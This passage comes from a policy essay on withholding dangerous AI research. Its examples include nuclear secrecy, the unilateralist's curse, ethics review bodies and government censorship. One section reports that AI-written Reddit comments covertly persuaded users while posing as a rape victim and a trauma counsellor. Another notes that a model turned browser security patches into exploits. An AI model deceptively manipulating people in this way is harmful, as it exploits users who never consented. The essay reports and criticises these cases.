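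Accounts also differ on why Columbia published in 1939. Weart says Pegram thought secrecy had become hopeless. Szilard blamed a misunderstanding. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the work and took this to mean the secret was out, but Szilard had told the man in confidence.

According to Weart, teams in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor was possible if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons. He credits only one team with showing that carbon was suitable, and only one with predicting plutonium's role. This suggests that withholding works better for a difficult measurement than for an idea that follows naturally from what everyone already knows.

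An AI finding is usually easier to check than the carbon figure was. A propagandist who wonders whether a chatbot changes minds can test it on a few hundred paid volunteers, and repeat the test if the result looks odd. The physicists also had advantages in withholding results that AI researchers lack. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, nearly all important American papers passed through one journal editor's office, and the war gave everyone a reason to cooperate. AI researchers can post a paper online without an editor's approval.

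### The Reddit experiment

A more recent case shows what can happen when researchers withhold a study that people have already heard about. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a symbol called a delta.

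The researchers described the experiment in a short anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Some replies used only the post itself. Others also used the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI system had guessed from earlier posts. The rest came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that the writers did not later delete.

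| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal information | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers claimed that the personalised replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular users, and that nobody on the forum had suggested an AI wrote the comments. But they left out more than half of the posts, which could make the results too favourable if people were more likely to delete a post when nobody had changed their mind. A delta is also just a public acknowledgement, and the summary reports no later check on whether people still held their new opinion. Personal information made hardly any difference, much as Hackenburg and colleagues found in their larger experiments.

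The people on the forum had not agreed to take part. The AI accounts pretended to be, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university, which had already given the lead researcher a formal warning, replied that it had no power to do so. It added that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance because the risks to participants were minimal.

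The researchers then decided not to publish the paper. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit was considering legal action, and that the university said the researchers had made the decision on their own. Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university said that it would investigate and that the committee would review such studies more strictly.

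The Reddit moderators objected to the lack of consent and, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, feared that publication would encourage more experiments of the same kind. That fear is a reason to withhold a paper even if its contents are harmless. Nobody involved seems to have argued that the findings were too dangerous to know, so the case isn't a precedent for treating research on persuasion as an information hazard.

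The case is still useful evidence about whether withholding works. The researchers had already shared their summary, and when they closed public access to it, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded. By then, reporters had repeated the main figures. Anyone who wanted to manipulate an online forum could learn that the approach seemed to work, but other scientists never got a full paper to check. Withholding the full paper may have been the right response to the lack of consent, but it would have done almost nothing to keep the knowledge from propagandists.

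### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers who want to publish a dangerous result often argue that somebody else will soon publish it anyway. This can be true of a particular paper. When Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private, the public could still download the Brown students' version.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because they want researchers to ask which rule the whole field should follow. They also reject the similar excuse that a paper adds little to what others have published, though they do consider whether attackers could make the discovery themselves. This distinction is sensible because researchers can't expect attackers to follow a rule the field agrees on.

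The argument that others will publish anyway can become true because people believe it. If ten teams each publish because they expect the others to, all ten will publish, even if every team would have preferred that nobody did. Something close to this happened in 1939. Joliot's team thought that scientists everywhere were working on the same question, but according to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and it had delayed its papers. Fermi then insisted on publishing because Joliot had.

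The rediscovery model can show how much a shared rule might add. Suppose two hostile groups would use a discovery in secret, eight university labs would publish it, and each of the ten finds it at a rate of 0.2. The hostile groups get the discovery when they find it themselves or when any lab publishes it. The table shows what happens as more labs agree to withhold it.

| Labs that would still publish | Expected wait until a hostile group has it | Chance of keeping it from them for a year |
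|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 months | 14% |
| 4 | 10 months | 30% |
| 1 | 20 months | 55% |
| 0 | 30 months | 67% |

A team that withholds a discovery on its own keeps it out of the wrong hands for an extra six months on average, while a rule that everyone follows adds two and a half years. Even if one lab ignores the rule, the wait is more than three times as long as with no rule.

However, imagining a rule doesn't make other labs follow it. If they are going to publish next month, a team that holds back alone gives up the credit, protects almost nobody, and may deprive defenders of a warning. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is therefore most useful before anyone has published, when the team can still ask the other labs what they plan to do. Szilard did this and came close to an agreement. If the labs refuse, the team has a much better reason to publish than when it was only guessing.

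Labs are also more likely to agree to withhold results if they lose less by it. Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the papers they couldn't publish, because they hadn't yet built a reputation. A promise like Breit's, to publish papers later with their original dates, would help AI researchers who worry about losing credit.

A researcher who asks what the whole field should do won't always favour secrecy. They might decide that any team that learns how to unmask anonymous critics should announce the finding but keep its tools private.

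### When secrecy attracts attention

Attempts to hide information can make people more interested in it. This is often called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous. People who try to prevent harm by hiding a dangerous discovery can therefore create an attention hazard by drawing interest to it.

The physicists' secrecy may have helped alert the Soviet Union to the work on an atomic bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one. It is uncertain how much his letter mattered, because Soviet spies were already sending reports about the British project.

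Szilard had drawn a similar conclusion from much less evidence. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram from Paris by mistake, and Szilard learned that it described Joliot's experiments as secret. He guessed that Joliot was studying fission. Weart notes that Joliot was, although it isn't clear what the telegram was about.

Such stories can't show how often secrecy backfires, because people rarely hear about secrets that went unnoticed. Turner's paper stayed out of print, and there is no sign that its absence alerted anyone. But the stories do suggest that withdrawing a paper reporters have already read is riskier than never submitting it, because the withdrawal draws far more attention. It is also conspicuous when a whole group of well-known researchers suddenly stops publishing on a subject. If AI labs wanted to hide a method of mass persuasion, they would do better to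 keep publishing their harmless work on persuasion and leave out only that method.

Defenders can also reveal a secret by acting on it. Epoch's list includes a report that an open model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the web browser Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. The developers had to write the repair where others could read it, and the repair showed where the flaw was. Similarly, if a social network suddenly started removing accounts with a particular pattern of behaviour, the people running false personas could work out what the network had learned. A discovery may therefore stop being secret once defenders start to use it, so they need to put their protections in place quickly.

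### Small groups and powerful states

Withholding a tool works best against small groups that could not build it themselves. They are unlikely to notice that a famous scientist has stopped publishing, and they mostly have to wait until somebody releases something they can use. The wait may be short if they only need a capable general model, and an open model may also cost them little to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about half as much to run on the open model GLM-5.2 as on a closed model of similar ability. The wait could be much longer if they need a specialised tool that nobody else has a reason to release.

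A wealthy state can repeat the work, steal it, or order a company within its borders to hand it over, and it can keep trying for years. In the model, a state that funds five separate teams counts as five groups, which shortens the expected wait accordingly.

States still fail to discover things, as Germany did with carbon, and they differ greatly in ability. A poor dictatorship with a small security service may depend on published methods or foreign suppliers almost as much as a political consultancy does. Withholding a tool for unmasking anonymous critics could protect people in that country for some time, even if it did nothing for people under a richer government.

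Secrecy offers limited protection against a political catastrophe, because the governments and security services that could permanently end a country's elections are mostly the ones best able to get the knowledge themselves. A lab that withholds a discovery can usually hope only to delay them.

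## Who should decide what is withheld

If several labs have made the same discovery, any one of them can make it public, and the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to do so. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even if everyone involved is careful and wants only what is best for society.

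### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten researchers have each found a better way to unmask anonymous critics, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%.

The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block a paper that ought to be published. Suppose a paper would warn dissidents about a real danger, and ten people must all approve it. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

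Ten separate labs with the same result will therefore tend to publish too much. A single company will tend to publish too little if its lawyers, security staff, press office and executives can each stop a paper. Telling researchers to be more cautious would help with the ten labs but make the company's problem worse.

Bostrom and colleagues model each person's estimate as the true value of publishing plus a random error. If the harm is as large as a typical error, each researcher has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a benefit, and the chance that at least one of four researchers publishes is about 50%. The curse is much weaker if the harm is enormous compared with the errors, because hardly anyone would misjudge it. This offers little reassurance about politically dangerous discoveries, since people disagree widely about how much damage they could do.

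### Pooling evidence, adjusting and voting

One remedy is for the researchers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but they may not know who else has made the discovery, and asking around could spread the information they are worried about. They may also still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

A researcher who can't consult anyone can require a larger expected benefit before she publishes. Her decision to publish makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against it, which is a sign that she may be wrong. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is often the person who most overestimated it. In one version of the model, a researcher in a group of four should publish only if the benefit looks at least as large as a typical error in her estimate, while a researcher acting alone would need only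 to expect some benefit.

The other remedy is to defer to a group or a rule when acting, while remaining free to disagree with it. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the curse, though nobody would accept it. A majority vote is more acceptable and usually more accurate. The table assumes that each person has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. In a group of ten, at least six people must be wrong for the majority to make the wrong decision.

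| People able to decide | Chance of a mistake if any one can act alone | Chance of a mistake by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.015% |

The figures for voting are too optimistic, because people in the same field make the same mistakes. AI researchers read the same papers and advance their careers by publishing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten trust the same faulty safety test and wrongly conclude that publication is safe, while each person's overall chance of error remains 10%. The chance that at least one would publish falls from 65% to about 45%, because their errors now overlap. But the chance that a majority is wrong rises to 5%, more than 300 times the figure in the table, and adding more voters of the same kind would not reduce it. It is therefore more important for a group to have members with different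 training and interests than to be large.

It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider a vote among people who could act, but they note that this may exclude people who avoided the work because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote on a new persuasion method would then leave out researchers who had refused to study persuasion. Bostrom and colleagues also mention including everyone the decision would affect. For a political discovery, that could mean every citizen, but citizens can't vote on a secret without learning it. A board could instead include people who represent them, such as election officials and civil-liberties lawyers.

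### The case for acting alone

Deferring to the group has an obvious drawback, which Bostrom and colleagues illustrate with the case of Daniel Ellsberg. In 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the others with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, since much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. But they argue that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They add that the unilateralist's curse could have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, and still do harm among modern scientists, who win prizes for originality. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post,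 uses their admission about history to argue against them.

The Ellsberg case matters more for political discoveries than for most others. The officials who had access to the Pentagon Papers belonged to the government that the papers embarrassed. Their agreement was weak evidence that secrecy served the public, because they shared a profession and an interest in keeping the papers secret. A researcher should give much less weight to a unanimous vote by her employer's executives to withhold a discovery than to the same vote by people who would gain nothing from withholding it.

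### Who knows enough, and who can be trusted

No possible decider is strong in knowledge, motives and accountability at once.

| Decider | Relevant knowledge | Interests that could distort the decision | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Knows the method best, but often little about politics or security | Credit, career, attachment to the work | Mainly reputation and conscience |
| Employer | Knows the method and may see how customers misuse similar tools | Profit and reputation | Answers to owners and directors, and to the public only through the law |
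| Peer reviewers and conferences | Know the field, but see the work late | Rivalry with authors, or the conference's prestige | Little, since reviewers are usually anonymous |
| Independent board | Can combine technical, political and security expertise, but must rely on what others submit | The wishes of whoever appoints and pays its members | Depends on its rules |
| State | May know from its intelligence services what attackers can do | Staying in power, or using the discovery itself | Elections, courts and the press, which the discovery might weaken |

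The researcher and her employer can act fastest and know most about the discovery, but they have a stake in the result. In theory, an independent board is the most promising choice because its designers can pick members who fill gaps in one another's knowledge and balance one another's interests. But someone has to create the board, pay for it and persuade researchers to use it.

The division of moral labour that Douglas discusses is a reason to give such a body most of the work. Lawyers can argue for their own clients because judges and the wider legal system are supposed to produce a just result. Similarly, scientists could concentrate on science if a specialist agency assessed how people might use their results. The agency's staff would be trained for the job, and they could assess a whole type of research at once, so that each team studying voice cloning wouldn't have to repeat the assessment.

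But he sees two problems with leaving everything to the agency. Scientists can rely on others to judge the danger only if someone is judging it, and for many kinds of research nobody is. Even with a good agency, a scientist should make at least a quick check herself when there is a clear and severe risk of misuse. This takes little effort and might catch a danger that the agency missed. So a researcher who discovers how to manipulate an election can't excuse herself by saying that the ethics board never objected, especially if the board was never supposed to consider elections.

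### The gap in research review

American universities already have ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect people who take part in studies. But the federal regulations that govern them, known as the Common Rule, deliberately exclude most of the harm at issue here. Under these rules, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy, among the risks it reviews.

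There is a sensible reason for this limit. Almost any study could affect society somehow, and a board that could reject research for its political effects might start rejecting research whose conclusions it disliked. But the limit has an odd result. If 50 volunteers chatted with a persuasive AI system in an experiment, a board would check that they had consented and that their data were secure, but it would not consider what might happen if a government used the same system on 50 million people. If the team tested the system only on existing data, the board might not review the study at all.

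Other kinds of review leave much the same gap. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity covers biology, not elections or surveillance. Research funders could ask about misuse before work begins, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that their criteria usually emphasise benefits. An applicant who discloses a serious danger may lose the grant to someone who didn't mention one.

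Congress has moved towards closing this part of the gap. The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act provides for the National Science Foundation to include ethical, social, safety and security considerations when it judges grant applications (American Educational Research Association [AERA], 2024). The foundation asked for public comments on this in 2024. *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024) drew on five years of experience with a review process at Stanford University.

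### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

That process, the Ethics and Society Review, covers risks to society that IRBs leave out. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) created it and describe its first year in *ESR*. They arranged for a large AI funding programme at Stanford to hold back grant money until researchers had completed the review, so that it would reach everyone who wanted the money, including people who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion.

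Each team wrote a short statement about the dangers its project might pose to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explained what it would do about them. The programme first chose projects on scientific merit, and then at least two members of a faculty panel read each statement. The panel included political scientists, philosophers and historians as well as computer scientists. It could ask a team to revise its plans and, as a last resort, recommend against funding.

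In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones for a further response, and it eventually supported every project. On 26 of the small projects, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

Lead researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All were willing to use the process again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their research. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the second figure, which is wide because so few people answered. In interviews about 15 projects, only four people could name a specific change they had made, though others were at an early stage and expected to make some. Some researchers had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of an ethics review, so the survey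 may overstate how popular the process would be elsewhere.

Two of the projects show how the panel handled political misuse. One team was developing AI to analyse satellite and aerial images. Authoritarian governments could use it for mass surveillance, but the team argued that these governments already had the resources to build similar systems. The panel warned that naming the danger did nothing to prevent misuse and suggested gathering data on existing surveillance in each area, but it did not require a reply. Another team was building a workplace stress sensor that repressive governments and employers could misuse. After further discussion, the team promised to explain in its papers how the design protected privacy and why this mattered.

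These were reasonable steps for projects with ordinary risks, but neither would stop a determined government. The process is also poorly suited to deciding what to publish. The panel reviews a project before the research begins, when nobody knows what the team will discover, and reviews it again only through annual grant reports. One researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped her weigh benefits against harms, which is the hardest part of any decision to withhold. Even so, an early review could be valuable for political discoveries if the panel asked a team to promise to return before publishing a dangerous result.

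The process would also be hard to expand. David Magnus, one of its founders, says in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. And a company that pays for its own research can ignore the panel, because it doesn't need Stanford's money.

### Ethics flags at AI conferences

Conferences can reach researchers from companies as well as universities. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined whether this reach gives conferences much influence. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The team traced 446 flagged papers that later appeared elsewhere after ICLR rejected them or their authors withdrew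 them.

| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods or procedures, including access to data | 76 | 17% |

The authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so reviewers at the next conference might easily miss it.

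The study shows a weakness in any attempt to restrict dangerous papers through peer review. If ten conferences would each reject a dangerous paper 90% of the time, an author who tries them all still has a 65% chance of getting it accepted somewhere. The figures don't show that 83% of the authors behaved badly, however. Some reviewers may have been wrong, and the study leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. Most of the flags also had nothing to do with threats to democracy.

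Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell each new conference about earlier flags, so that an independent reviewer can check whether the concern still applies. They also propose that authors submit their plans for ethics review before doing the work. Both proposals would counter the unilateralist's curse by making conferences more consistent, but neither would prevent an author from posting the paper online.

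### The bird flu papers

A state can bring more expertise and authority to such decisions than a conference can. By 2011, two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which suggested that it might also spread between people. The US biosecurity board first wanted their papers redacted, but reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts.

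The reversal can make the board look indecisive, but it also shows an advantage of temporary restraint. The board could change its mind because the details were still private. If it had first supported publication and later had doubts, it would have been too late to withhold the details. But the board intervened only after the experiments were finished and the journals had the papers, and it could only give advice.

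In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers voluntarily agreed to stop experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. Douglas points out that any of them could have broken the agreement, yet the pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year. It helped that few groups were doing such work, as with the physicists' secrecy in 1940, but that isn't true of research on AI and political persuasion.

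State advice is also easier to trust on bird flu than on political discoveries, because governments don't normally want their own citizens to catch the flu, while some want to identify their critics.

### The Progressive and information "born secret"

In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine's staff had pieced the explanation together from unclassified sources. They believed that secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. The government relied on the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone who has never worked for the government.

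A federal judge temporarily blocked the article. Such an order is a prior restraint, in which the government prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts allow this only in narrow circumstances, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, before a higher court could rule. *The Progressive* then published its article, and no court has settled whether the born secret doctrine is constitutional.

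Bostrom and colleagues treat the article as a possible example of the unilateralist's curse, though they think it may be too early to say whether publishing it was a mistake. The magazine's staff had a serious argument about democratic control, but if they were wrong about the danger, everyone else would have to bear the consequences.

The doctrine has also caused problems for researchers and the public. In the early years, scientists often couldn't tell what they were allowed to discuss, and some people urged the government to publish detailed lists of what was not secret. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work. Critics warned that officials could use the same secrecy to hide accidents. In 1961 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in North Carolina, and engineers judged that one of the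 bombs had been a single safety switch away from exploding. Citizens need to know about such accidents to judge whether their government is handling the weapons safely.

The born secret doctrine covers only nuclear information, so it gives the US government no power over a paper on persuasion or surveillance. A similar law for AI would threaten free inquiry much more, because so many people use AI and so much of it has ordinary purposes. If Congress still wanted such a law, it could follow a narrower rule that the government has applied to some methods of separating uranium. Researchers could work on these methods openly until the methods showed a reasonable potential to produce useful amounts of nuclear material. An equivalent rule for AI would restrict only work that had demonstrated a specific capability, such as reliably identifying dissidents who carefully hide their identities.

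American law limits the government's power to block publication much more than it limits an employer's. The constitutional protection against prior restraint doesn't stop a company from requiring its staff to sign confidentiality agreements, so a researcher may have a right to publish that she can't use without losing her job.

### When the government is the danger

In cryptography, a state agency has judged research that limits its own power. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and decodes messages, so strong public encryption makes its work harder. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineering society that publishing research on encryption could break export rules. The agency later persuaded researchers to submit papers for voluntary review before publication. The arrangement lasted about a decade, until commercial uses of encryption made it unworkable. Meanwhile the NSA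 reviewed applications for research grants and tried to influence the strength of a national encryption standard.

The agency had a legitimate reason to worry, since foreign enemies could also use encryption. But encryption protects dissidents and journalists, and an agency that wants to read messages is badly placed to judge how much protection those people should have.

The conflict is sharper for a discovery that would help a government stay in power. If a university lab finds a way to identify anonymous critics, a secrecy order could keep the method from the public and give it to the security service. The order would look the same whether officials meant to protect the critics or arrest them. So the state shouldn't have the sole power to withhold a discovery that officials could use against citizens. The state has a much stronger claim to a role when the likely attackers are outsiders,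 such as foreign propagandists, and election officials need time to prepare.

An independent board could reduce this conflict, but only if the government doesn't control its members. Suppose five members decide by majority vote whether to block a useful warning. Each honest member has a 10% chance of wrongly voting to block it, independent of the others, and members the government controls always vote to block it.

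| Members the government controls | Chance that the board blocks the warning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 100% |

The board becomes much less reliable well before the government has a majority. Courts, universities, professional bodies and opposition parties could each appoint a member, and long terms would make it harder to replace all the members at once. Requiring a larger majority for secrecy would also help. If blocking the warning took four votes out of five, a government that controlled two members would block it only about 3% of the time. But the same rule would make it harder to withhold a dangerous discovery, so it suits findings better than finished tools.

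**Time limits** make secrecy end unless someone renews it. If the board had to vote again every six months, a government that wanted permanent secrecy would have to keep winning votes, and new members could reconsider the case. This works for a finding that becomes safer to publish once defences are ready, but it works badly for a tool that unmasks dissidents, which might be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. The board could apply the limit to the finding itself and review the tool separately.

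**A right of appeal** lets a researcher challenge the board's decision before a court that can examine the evidence in private. This protects against arbitrary censorship only if the courts are independent. Researchers are likely to appeal only when they want to publish, and if the board wrongly allowed a dangerous paper, nobody else would know enough to challenge it. A public advocate with access to the secret material could argue whichever side the researcher and the board had neglected.

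**Published reasons** let citizens see how the board uses its power. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's proposed list of rejected papers is one way to do this. If revealing even the topic would be dangerous, the board could still publish how many results it is withholding, how long it has withheld them, and how its members voted. It could also publish examples of research it will never restrict, which would spare researchers the uncertainty that early nuclear scientists faced. Outsiders can't check the reasons against the evidence, so reasons are of limited use if the board is dishonest. But the published counts would still reveal a sudden rise in secret decisions before an election, which the board would find hard to explain.

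**Telling several parties or countries** keeps a single government from having sole knowledge of a discovery. A lab could brief legislators from the ruling party and the opposition together, or inform regulators in several democracies. If one of them tried to exploit the discovery, the others would know what to look for. But every extra recipient might leak or use it. Opposition politicians could want a method of mass persuasion as much as ministers do, and a foreign government might use it against the lab's home country. Sending secret research abroad could also be a crime. So this safeguard works best for warnings about what a technique can do and how to detect it. Sharing the technique itself is much riskier.

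Like court supervision of surveillance tools, these safeguards could fail under an authoritarian government. They are most useful if a country sets them up while its courts and legislature still work, before anyone knows which party a discovery would help.

If democratic institutions have already failed, a researcher may have to act alone. Under Bostrom and colleagues' principle, she should still allow for the chance that she is the one making the mistake. Deferring to the government wouldn't solve that problem, because its judgement is biased in a known direction. She could consult a few people who don't share her employer or her politics, and imagine how the citizens at risk would vote on whether to withhold the discovery.
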